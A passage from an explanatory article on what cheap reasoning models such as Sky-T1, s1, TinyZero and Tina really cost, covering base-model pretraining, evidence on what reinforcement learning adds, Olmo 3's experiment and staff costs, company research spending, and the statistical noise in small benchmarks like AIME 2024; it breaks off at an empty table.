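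They present reinforcement learning as the simpler alternative, with no teacher to run. But their starting model was itself distilled from R1. They chose it because it did best of four candidates after 150 steps of reinforcement learning each, ahead of two ordinary Qwen models and an earlier reasoning model of their own. DeepSeek had already paid for the distillation, and the $26,000 covers only the three stages of the final training, so the trials also appear to be extra.

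Unlike the other models in the table, VibeThinker-1.5B began with a plain pretrained model, so its $7,800 covers more of the work, including fine-tuning on worked solutions before the reinforcement learning. However, most of its training data came from public datasets, and the figure counts only Weibo's GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues correctly call this a post-training cost in the body of their paper, but they write in the conclusion that the model was "developed for under $8,000", which suggests the cost of the whole project.

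The same company relied heavily on teachers for a larger successor in June 2026. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had "strong teacher models" write several solutions to each problem. For newly generated problems with no known answer, they had the teachers try each problem repeatedly and took the majority answer as correct. A price based on the student's training hours would leave out those attempts.

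ReasonMaxxer is cheaper than Tina, and its cost figure includes more of the search. The starting model attempts 150 problems 20 times each, and the method keeps 50 problems on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. It then finds the small share of tokens where the model's predictions were most uncertain. It uses LoRA to make the choices from successful attempts more likely at those points and the choices from failed attempts less likely. The model writes all its attempts before training instead of writing new ones at every step.

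The $4 includes generating the attempts, trying four uncertainty thresholds and choosing the best checkpoint. Akgül and colleagues chose the checkpoint using 50 separate problems instead of the final tests. The $4 is a more complete price than Tina's $9, which left out the search for step 450. The team applied the method to eight starting models for a total of $59. The most expensive, with 32 billion parameters, cost $25.

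## What the pretrained models had already supplied

Sky-T1, TinyZero, s1 and Tina all descend from Alibaba's free Qwen2.5 models, and none of their headline figures includes the cost of pretraining those models. That cost can be estimated with the method Epoch AI applied to V3, because Alibaba has published the models' sizes and how much text they were trained on.

### What it would cost to train Qwen2.5 again

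Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and Alibaba's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the pretraining data at 18 trillion tokens. For TinyZero's 3-billion-parameter base, and for the 32-billion-parameter model behind Sky-T1 and s1, that gives:

- 6 × 3 billion × 18 trillion = 3.2 × 10²³ operations
- 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion = 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations

At its peak, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for pretraining. If the chips averaged 40 per cent of that, each would get through 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the replacement costs are:

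| Qwen2.5 size | GPU-hours | Replacement cost | Cheap model | Cost of base ÷ headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 112,500 | $225,000 | Tina ($9) | 25,000 |
| 3 billion | 225,000 | $450,000 | TinyZero ($30) | 15,000 |
| 32 billion | 2,400,000 | $4,800,000 | Sky-T1 ($450) | 10,700 |
| 32 billion | 2,400,000 | $4,800,000 | s1 ($50) | 96,000 |

The figure in Tina's row is slightly too low, because Tina descends from Qwen2.5-Math. Alibaba made that model by training Qwen2.5 on over 1 trillion more tokens of mathematics, according to *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025). For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, this extra training would add about $12,500.

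DeepSeek's accounts offer a check on the largest estimate. Pretraining V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly fewer than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took, and DeepSeek put the cost at $5.3 million. At the same cost per operation, pretraining the Qwen model, which Sky-T1 and s1 built on for free, would have cost $5.6 million.

Other assumptions can roughly halve or double the totals. At 50 per cent of peak speed and $1.16 an hour, the low price that one study used for V3, the 3-billion model would cost $0.2 million and the 32-billion model $2.2 million. At 25 per cent and $3 an hour, they would cost $1.1 million and $11.5 million. *Puro-2B* gives a still higher figure, $1.5 million, for Llama-3.2-3B, which is the same size as TinyZero's model.

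The estimates also assume that Alibaba trained every model size on all 18 trillion tokens, which it may not have done. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) says that most models in the previous generation were trained on 7 trillion tokens and the smallest on 12 trillion. Training cost is proportional to the number of tokens, so a 3-billion-parameter model trained on half the data would cost half as much.

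Even so, these sums are closer to a minimum than to the full cost. They cover one successful run per model and exclude the cost of gathering and cleaning the text. The free base model also relied on earlier models. Alibaba used Qwen2 models to filter the data and two of them, with 72 billion parameters each, to generate synthetic text on mathematics, code and other subjects. By the same method, pretraining one model of that size on 7 trillion tokens would cost $4.2 million, though only part of that is attributable to Qwen2.5.

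### Evidence from before the cheap step

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model that NovaSky and the s1 team started from, had also been through post-training. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes over 1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning, including step-by-step mathematics solutions that Alibaba had selected by rejection sampling, and 70,000 new logic questions. Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed, the second using DeepSeek's group method. Alibaba had therefore already trained the model to work through problems in steps, though it did not write very long traces, and NovaSky went too far in describing its student as having no reasoning capabilities.

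Its scores agree, since it already solved 84 per cent of the Math500 problems before the s1 team trained it.

Muennighoff and colleagues attributed s1's gains partly to Qwen's pretraining. *LIMO* (2025), which also used very few training examples, hypothesized more generally that a few hundred examples can be enough if pretraining has already encoded the necessary knowledge and the examples show the model how to work through a problem at length. The number of examples needed would then depend on how complete the model's knowledge is, regardless of the task's difficulty.

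The s1 result is consistent with that hypothesis but can't prove it, because the examples also contained Gemini's reasoning, and s1.1 had shown that the choice of teacher matters. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test because it has no teacher, so whatever the trained model can do must come from its pretraining or its own practice.

### Many attempts at each problem

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, researchers at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem on a share p of its attempts, then:

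chance of solving it within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem only 2 per cent of the time has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves problems, while pass@k with a large k measures how many it can solve at all.

Training can raise a model's average single-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve given many attempts. Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent. Training that raises the first rate to 60 per cent and lowers the second to zero would improve the average score from 16 to 30 per cent, but the model would no longer solve the second problem in any number of attempts.

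The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion on six sets of mathematics problems. The trained versions did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

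Some of the base model's correct answers could have been lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 12 per cent chance of finding the answer in 128 attempts and 64 per cent in 1,024. To check, the Tsinghua researchers read the working behind correct answers to the hardest solved problems. The base model had solved 25 of these in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 24 had at least one sound solution. For AIME 2024 the count was five out of six, after the researchers set aside one ambiguous case. The pattern also held for programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test.

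On this evidence, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at problems they could already sometimes solve. That reliability is worth paying for because, without an answer key, nobody can pick the one correct solution out of 128. A model that is right on the first attempt 42.5 per cent of the time is therefore much more useful than one that is right 26.1 per cent of the time. But the ability to solve these problems at all came from the money already spent on pretraining.

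### Rewards that carry no information

A stranger experiment seemed to support the same conclusion. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by the group method and replaced the correct rewards with useless or misleading ones. The model began at 49.4 per cent on Math500:

| What earned the reward | Gain on Math500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
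| Particular wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters as much improvement as correct rewards. Coin tosses can't teach mathematics, so the improvement must have come from something already in the model. With the same training, Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly stayed about level or got worse.

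Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of reasoning in Python code, which it did in 65 per cent of its answers even though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and the others 28.0 per cent. After training with any of the useless rewards, the share with code rose to about 90 per cent or more. That rise can't explain the whole 21-point gain, because if accuracy within each style had stayed the same, going from 65 to 90 per cent would have added only about 8 points.

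In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues suggest that coin-toss rewards favour a habit because of clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 per cent, an update can raise a token's probability from 50 to 60 per cent before the rule takes effect. For a token at 85 per cent, the limit would be 102 per cent, which is impossible to reach. The rule therefore restrains increases for less likely tokens but not for the most likely ones, so random rewards end up strengthening what the model already tends to write.

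Some of the gain may also have come from a low starting score. In the *Spurious Rewards* experiments, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.6 per cent on Math500 before training. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) includes in its survey of faulty rewards an experiment in which the same model started at 4.8 per cent and reached 72.0, even though the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions were reversed. The gap between the two starting scores can't reflect a difference in mathematical ability, because the model was the same. Prompts and answer formats can make that much difference, and training quickly corrects a format problem. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu therefore argue that a trained model should at least beat its starting model when the starting model is given a better prompt, which costs nothing.

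### Test questions in the pretraining data

There is a less flattering explanation for Qwen's gains. The model may have seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each benchmark problem and asked them to continue. The table shows how often the model reproduced the rest of the problem word for word, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
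|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6 per cent of the Math500 problems without seeing their endings. The drop to zero on tests that appeared after Qwen2.5 is strong evidence that the older problems were in its training data. Alibaba may not have included them on purpose, since public code repositories hold both the problems and their solutions.

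The finding matters for the cheap models because much of the evidence for Sky-T1, s1 and Tina came from Math500 and AIME 2024. The s1 team had removed training examples that overlapped with its test questions, but it could not do the same for the 18 trillion tokens used to pretrain Qwen. Wu and colleagues mainly studied 7-billion-parameter models, so the extent of the problem at 32 billion is uncertain, though a larger model trained on the same text could well have memorised more. The objection doesn't apply to TinyZero, because a program generated its puzzles at random.

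To test whether leaked problems explained the gains from random rewards, the team generated new arithmetic problems of 5 and 10 steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. When the reward reflected how close an answer came to the right one, the model improved steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results and at most small gains, which faded on the longer problems, and rewarding bad answers ruined the model's performance. *Spurious Rewards* reports similar results on AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended. There, rewards based on anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

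The arithmetic experiment also counts against the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent. With accurate rewards, Qwen's average reward rose above the best the untrained model had achieved in 16 attempts, though Llama's didn't pass the equivalent mark. Wu and colleagues think Qwen learned to chain single steps it could already do well into longer calculations. The Tsinghua comparison gave the untrained model hundreds of attempts, which makes its best result much harder to beat, so the two findings don't contradict each other outright.

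Leaked problems might also have inflated the base models' scores in the Tsinghua comparison, which included Math500 and AIME 2024. Leaks are unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because it also appeared with Llama and in programming.

### Longer training and later findings

The most serious objection to the Tsinghua study is that its models weren't trained for long enough or at a large enough scale. The study left open whether more training would eventually take a model past its base. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 320 H200s to apply reinforcement learning to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The paper concludes that training starts with a discovery phase, in which the range of solvable problems grows, and then enters a long sharpening phase.

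The Tsinghua runs didn't show this early rise. Size and the algorithm are two possible reasons. Tang and colleagues chose their algorithm because it strengthens unlikely tokens, which ordinary clipping holds back. Yet they still give the base model much of the credit for the growth they found, describing the discoveries as abilities dormant since pretraining and calling the pretrained model's knowledge a "rigid upper bound". *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base.

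Researchers also still disagree about why random rewards can improve a model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that useless rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. But Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains from random rewards in Llama models too, which contamination in Qwen can't explain. They also doubt that clipping provides a useful signal. They argue that random rewards do little harm to a model that is usually right, because it writes few wrong answers that could be rewarded.

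In October 2026, Mao, Yu and colleagues tested these explanations in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used OLMo, whose developers publish copies of the model saved throughout its pretraining. They applied the same reinforcement learning, with correct rewards, to two copies that had each scored 3.5 per cent on synthetic arithmetic problems. In their best runs, one copy reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent.

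This is the clearest evidence that a base model's score understates what it supplies. The same training that raised one copy's score to 55 per cent did almost nothing for the other, yet anyone who looked only at the two starting scores would have credited the training with the whole rise.

Mao and colleagues found that the effect of rewards changed in three stages as pretraining went on. At first, even correct rewards achieved little. Later, correct rewards worked but random ones had only a weak effect. Random rewards began to produce large gains only in mid-training, when developers follow general web text with selected, high-quality material. The problems were synthetic, so memorised answers can't explain all of these results.

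In one experiment, the team trained two copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on identical answers with identical random rewards. One copy came from the end of ordinary pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. The team trained each copy 16 times on each of two sets of answers. The average gains were 0.6 and 2.9 points for the earlier copy and 4.5 and 13.7 for the later one. Since the answers and rewards were the same, the number of wrong answers rewarded by luck can't explain the difference. The later copy's results also varied widely between runs. Its best run rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, while many others gained little.

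At the rates used above for Qwen, the extra 5 billion tokens would cost about $290, compared with $227,000 for the 3.9 trillion tokens before them. Llama likewise improved at Countdown after 8.3 million well-chosen tokens. How easily a base model can be turned into a reasoner may depend less on additional spending on pretraining than on what the text contains, though the selected text only works on top of the expensive pretraining that came before it.

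In TinyZero and probably in Tina, the cheap training step mostly strengthened what the starting model could already do. Sky-T1 and s1 also learned something new from their teacher models. In all four, the training relied on mathematical knowledge that the starting model already had.

### Whether to count a free base model

There is a good case for leaving the base model's pretraining out of the price, because a download costs almost nothing and Alibaba's money is spent whether or not another team uses the model. If every project built on Qwen2.5-32B added $4.8 million to its costs, a thousand projects would report $4.8 billion for pretraining that happened once. Dividing the cost among the users avoids this. With 10,000 users, an illustrative number, each would bear $480 for the 32-billion-parameter model, slightly more than Sky-T1's $450 headline figure, or $45 for TinyZero's smaller one.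 Each share would shrink as more people downloaded the model.

It is also hard to say how far back a fuller account of the costs should go. Qwen2.5 was trained partly on text that Qwen2 had generated, and both were trained on books, websites and code that other people had produced. V3 also built on a great deal of public research. Every technology builds on earlier work, and people don't normally count the cost of that work in the price of a new product.

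Zero is therefore the right price for the base model when estimating what a team must pay today. A university group that wants to repeat Sky-T1 needs $450 for computing, not $4.8 million. Zero is also the right price when comparing projects that started from the same model, such as Tina and DeepScaleR. However, Alibaba released the 32-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, but the 3-billion-parameter model under its own Qwen Research licence, so a company planning to sell a model derived from TinyZero would have to check whether the base model's licence allowed it.

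Counting the pretrained model as free is wrong when the question is what it costs to create reasoning ability. That question arises in any comparison with R1, and for a country or company that can't download a suitable model or wants a better one than any available. To make Sky-T1, such a country or company would first have to spend something like $4.8 million on pretraining. The $450 would then be about 0.01 per cent of the total, even before adding the cost of a teacher model.

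The two costs also cannot be divided according to the points each stage added, because the gain from fine-tuning depends on the base model. s1's $20 fine-tuning run raised the number of AIME 2024 questions the student solved from 8 to 15, but the OLMo experiment shows that the same run on a different base might have added one question or none.

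## What experiments, failed runs and staff add

The $4.8 million estimate for replacing Qwen2.5-32B assumes that the training run works the first time and that the developer already knows the recipe. The Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind the OLMo models, has published enough about a model of the same size to test both assumptions. In late 2025 it released Olmo 3, a family of 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, along with the training data, code and logs. The family includes a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think 32B, built on a base model that the institute pretrained itself.

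### Fifty-six days on 1,024 GPUs

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, wanted a more representative figure than a final-run price. They counted the days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s reserved for Olmo 3:

- 56 × 24 × 1,024 = 1,376,256 GPU-hours
- 1,376,256 × $2 = $2.75 million

This sum covers idle GPUs, restarts, repeated runs and testing. The institute also measured the final runs alone, and Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, list their GPU-hours by stage. The table prices both counts at $2 per GPU-hour:

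| Stage | GPU-hours in final runs | Final-run price | Days on the cluster | Price of those days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | $2,101,000 | 44.5 | $2,187,000 |
| Mid-training | 29,058 | $58,000 | 1.5 | $74,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 23,497 | $47,000 | 1 | $49,000 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18,070 | $36,000 | 2 | $98,000 |
| Preference training | 661 | $1,300 | about 2 | $98,000 |
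| Reinforcement learning | 95,900 | $192,000 | 5 | $246,000 |
| **Total** | **1,217,473** | **$2,435,000** | **56** | **$2,753,000** |

(Preference training teaches the model from pairs of better and worse answers. Its two days are what remains of the nine that Ettinger and colleagues give for post-training.)

The 56 days cost only 13 per cent more than the final runs, because pretraining makes up most of both totals. For the three post-training stages, the cluster time cost nearly twice as much as the final runs. In supervised fine-tuning, the team tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, and merged two of the resulting models. About half of that training went into models it didn't use. The team then spent 12 hours testing, merging and confirming its choice, which comes to about $25,000 for the whole cluster. The institute gives no separate total for evaluation,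 but notes that it takes a larger share of the computing in post-training.

Hardware trouble also cost money. Preference training needed about 18 hours for a full set of trials, but an unstable cluster stretched it over several days. Reinforcement learning lost at least one day of its five. Ettinger and colleagues don't price the crashes during pretraining, but their figures allow an estimate. At full speed, each GPU processed 1,960 tokens a second, and the run covered 5.5 trillion tokens. It used 512 GPUs for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for 35:

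- Without interruptions: 5.5 trillion ÷ 1,960 ÷ 3,600 = 779,000 GPU-hours
- As it happened: (9.5 × 24 × 512) + (35 × 24 × 1,024) = 977,000 GPU-hours

Crashes, restarts and slow running therefore added about 25 per cent, or $395,000. With the higher pretraining count in the table, they would have added 35 per cent.

After the release, the team continued its best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs to make Olmo 3.1 Think. This added about $226,000 to the $2.75 million, although the reinforcement learning hours in the table may already include part of this extension.

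### The runs before the final runs

Even the $2.75 million pays for little more than carrying out a recipe that the institute had already developed on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. Morrison and colleagues measured that earlier work too. Their totals cover both sizes of Olmo 3, with and without reasoning, and include searches for good settings, experiments with the mixture of training data, ablations and failed runs:

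| Stage | GPU-hours in final runs | GPU-hours in all runs | Price of all runs at $2 | All runs ÷ final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | $8.1 million | 3.2 |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | $5.0 million | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 21,293 | 299,635 | $0.6 million | 14 |
| Preference training | 1,947 | 67,269 | $0.1 million | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | $2.8 million | 12 |
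| **Total** | **1,485,329** | **8,335,040** | **$16.7 million** | **5.6** |

The final runs used 17.8 per cent of the GPU-hours, so a final-run price of $3.0 million would leave out another $13.7 million of computing. The reinforcement learning experiments alone took 1.3 million GPU-hours, about nine times the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1.

The multiple is much lower for pretraining than for any other stage, because pretraining runs are so large that experiments add proportionally less. The cheap models involved only post-training, so multiplying their headline figures by 5.6 would probably understate what their teams spent. The s1 team's known runs used about 65 times the GPU time of its final run, and Tina's full bill was 58 times its $9 headline figure.

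The $16.7 million still excludes the cost of synthetic data. The institute generated training examples and filtered problems on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, using 4.9 million GPU-hours on AMD chips. Those hours aren't comparable with H100-hours, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that the work used slightly more electricity than all the final runs combined.

An earlier study from the same institute gives a much lower share for experiments. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) counted 813 development runs for a series of models with up to 13 billion parameters. These runs used 680,000 of the project's 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 per cent. The later paper gives the earlier share as about 50 per cent of the total, but that figure compares the electricity used in development with the electricity used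 in final training (459 megawatt-hours against 913). Measured in GPU-hours in both studies, the share rose from 41 to 82 per cent, a steeper increase than the later paper reports.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell attribute the rise to the number of stages. The earlier work was mostly pretraining, with one main cycle of experiments, while Olmo 3 needed at least six. Reasoning makes the later cycles more expensive because each reinforcement learning experiment has to generate long answers. Olmo 3's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the GPUs that updated the model spent about 75 per cent of their time waiting for these answers.

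Most of this spending was probably on deliberate experiments, though the Olmo 3 accounts don't separate out failed runs. The share that went to failed runs and preliminary work differed widely between two smaller research projects. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 GPU-hours to failed runs, pilots and tuning settings. *LinMix* (2026) reports 34,000 GPU-hours of experiments but estimates 51,000 for the whole project, so preliminary work and failed jobs made up a third.

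### Final runs at three companies

A non-profit that publishes its experiments might run more of them than a company would. Financial documents suggest that companies also spend most of their research computing on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share for three developers on behalf of Epoch AI:

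| Developer | Period of spending | Computing for research and development | Share in final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI total comes from press reports of documents shown to investors in September 2024, so it partly rests on projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took this to mean two years and doubled the research figure. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. For the o-series reasoning models,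 it assumed that the extra training used 1 to 30 per cent as much computing as the base model.

These ranges are wide, but the main finding holds across them. Even with every GPT-4.5 assumption at its upper limit, the run would cost $1.2 billion, only 24 per cent of the $5 billion.

The spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, come from the companies' own filings. Denain and Wu estimated the arithmetic needed for each released model and converted it to dollars using a range of chip efficiencies and rental prices. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the share of MiniMax's total spending that went to final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research behind those models.

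The company figures cover a whole research budget, including models the company never releases and ideas it may use years later, so only part of the other 77 to 90 per cent is a cost of the models released that year. The Olmo 3 figures cover one family of models. The two methods still give similar shares, which is good evidence that final runs are usually the smaller part of the spending.

Development costs can rise even as the cost of the final run falls. GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thought GPT-5 probably took more once experiments were included. Epoch AI based this on OpenAI's projected spending on research computing, which rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments may have grown further since then. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was doubling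 roughly every month in autumn 2026. Morrison and colleagues had warned that automated research could add to the cost of experimentation.

### Staff

The filings also show what employees cost. Epoch AI found that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research computing in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of the year. Staff therefore added 34 to 39 cents to each dollar of research computing. These sums cover all employees, including those who sell the products, so the researchers alone cost less. (Epoch's two MiniMax totals for computing don't fit together, because the nine-month figure is slightly higher than the twelve-month one. If the twelve-month total is too low, the final-run share is below 22.6 per cent.)

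The Olmo 3 cost figures exclude staff. *Olmo 3* names about 30 core contributors. If each worked on it for a year at an illustrative $200,000, their work would cost $6 million, twice the price of all the final runs.

### Finding the right settings

Some of the most expensive experiments test choices that take only a few lines of code. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out which choices matter in reinforcement learning. Even at $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its H800s, that would cost more than $800,000. The study, done largely at Meta, used Nvidia's newer and more expensive GB200s.

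Short tests can pick the wrong settings. Khatri and colleagues found that a model's score during training follows an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (H ÷ C)ᴮ)

Here C is the computing used so far, H is the amount at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose two recipes start at 20 per cent and B is 1. The first has a ceiling of 50 per cent and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 60 per cent and needs 3,000. After 1,000 GPU-hours, the first has reached 35 per cent and the second 30. After 16,000, the first has reached 48 per cent and the second 54. A team that could afford only the short test would choose the first recipe, even though the second does better in the longer run.

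The researchers first tested individual choices on a model with 8 billion parameters. Each test used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, because some choices made training unstable beyond that point. They trained the stable ones for longer and combined the best into a recipe named ScaleRL. They then reverted its components one at a time, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, to check that each still helped. They also ran the full recipe three times to measure random variation, and found a margin of about 2 percentage points in the ceiling. Finally, they trained one model for 100,000 GPU-hours, and its scores closely followed the curve they had fitted to the first half of the run.

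One of the most valuable changes was to do the arithmetic in the model's last layer at higher precision. In an early test, this raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. In the finished recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one. It took many thousands of GPU-hours to learn when this setting matters, but others can now copy it for almost nothing. Khatri and colleagues took the idea from MiniMax and built ScaleRL from existing methods.

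### What a follower can skip

A published recipe lets other teams use what its developers learned from failed experiments without repeating them. A team that reads *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* can start with settings that remained stable for 100,000 GPU-hours. A team that downloads Olmo 3's data and code doesn't need to repeat the 2.4 million GPU-hours of experiments behind its mid-training and data mixtures. Tina's developers saved money this way by taking most of their settings from two open projects. Patel and colleagues expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately, even though some had taken DeepSeek months to develop.

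Secrecy only partly prevents this. Denain and Wu point out that followers can also learn from rumours, train on a leading model's output or study its behaviour. Once followers know that something is possible, they also know where to concentrate their efforts. If these shortcuts save a lot of experimentation, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their research computing to final runs than the leaders do. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's, as predicted, but Z.ai's was only slightly higher than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

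Teams that follow an existing recipe usually still have to search for the best settings. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is too undeveloped to predict those settings for a given base model, so they tried four learning rates on the 32-billion-parameter model even though they had already developed the recipe on smaller ones.

A simplified example shows how much the ratio can change. Suppose three teams each make a final run costing $100,000. The pioneer spends $4.60 on other runs for every dollar of the final run, as the Allen Institute did. The follower applies a published recipe to a different base model and spends $50,000 on trials and testing. The repeater uses the same base, data and settings as the original and spends $5,000 on testing. Each team's staff cost 35 cents per dollar of computing:

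| | Pioneer | Follower | Repeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Other runs and testing | $460,000 | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Staff | $196,000 | $52,500 | $36,750 |
| **Whole project** | **$756,000** | **$202,500** | **$141,750** |
| **Whole project ÷ final run** | **7.6** | **2.0** | **1.4** |

All three could truthfully announce a $100,000 model, though the pioneer spent more than five times as much as the repeater.

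The final-run cost is still the right starting point for a team repeating the work, because the first team's $460,000 went toward knowledge that others can now get free. Even the first team's spending should not necessarily all be counted toward one model. The $13.7 million of experiments behind Olmo 3 produced several models, along with lessons the institute can use in later ones.

For very small runs, though, wages cost more than computing even when someone is only repeating a published run. If an engineer paid $50 an hour spends an eight-hour day setting up and checking a repeat of s1's training, the labour costs $400 and the GPUs about $20.

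## Whether the cheap models matched the ones they were compared with

A title such as "Train your own O1 preview model within $450" makes a claim about ability as well as price. The prices were roughly right for the final training runs, but the claims about ability rested mostly on a few mathematics tests. The most quoted of these, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions.

### Thirty questions

On a test that size, one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model solves a share p of n questions, the standard error of its score is:

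standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The standard error of a 50 per cent score on 30 questions is 9 points, so a model whose true rate is 50 per cent will score below 32 or above 68 about one time in 20. Sky-T1's lead of one question over o1-preview is therefore almost no evidence that it is the better model. Even s1's lead of 12 points is no larger than the standard error of the gap between two such scores, which is about 13 points. The true error is somewhat smaller because both models answered the same questions, but it is still too large for us to conclude that s1 is better.

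The science results, where both cheap models lost, are much firmer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, Sky-T1 trailed o1-preview by 18 points and s1 trailed it by 14, while the standard error of a gap is a little under 5 points. s1's 7.5-point lead over o1-preview on Math500 is also too large to be chance, since the standard error of a gap on 500 questions is about 2 points. But in the same table, the model that s1 was trained from was already within 1.5 points of o1-preview before the $20 training.

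Muennighoff and colleagues published error ranges for their comparison of training sets. They drew questions at random from each test, with repeats, 10,000 times, and recorded the gap between two models' scores each time. For training on all 59,000 examples instead of the selected 1,000, the 95 per cent range on AIME was −13 to +20 points, so the model trained on the full collection might solve four fewer questions or six more. The paper concludes that the larger set brings no substantial gain, but AIME alone can't show that. The Math500 range is narrower, at −2.6 to +2.2 points, and supports the conclusion better.

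The selected set clearly beat a random 1,000 examples on AIME, though the true difference could be as small as one question. On GPQA-Diamond, none of the four alternative sets differed clearly from the selected one.

These ranges don't cover how scores would vary if the team trained each model again. Scores also change when the same finished model is tested again. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) reports that three models' scores over four rounds of testing had standard deviations of 6 to 8 points on AIME 2024, compared with less than 1 point on a larger mathematics test. Averaging many rounds, as DeepSeek did with its 64 answers per question, removes most of this variation but doesn't make 30 questions representative of mathematics.

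### The same model, different scores

NovaSky and the s1 team started from the same Qwen model and compared their results with the same rivals, yet their tables disagree about what those models scored:

| Model | Test | Sky-T1 announcement | s1 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
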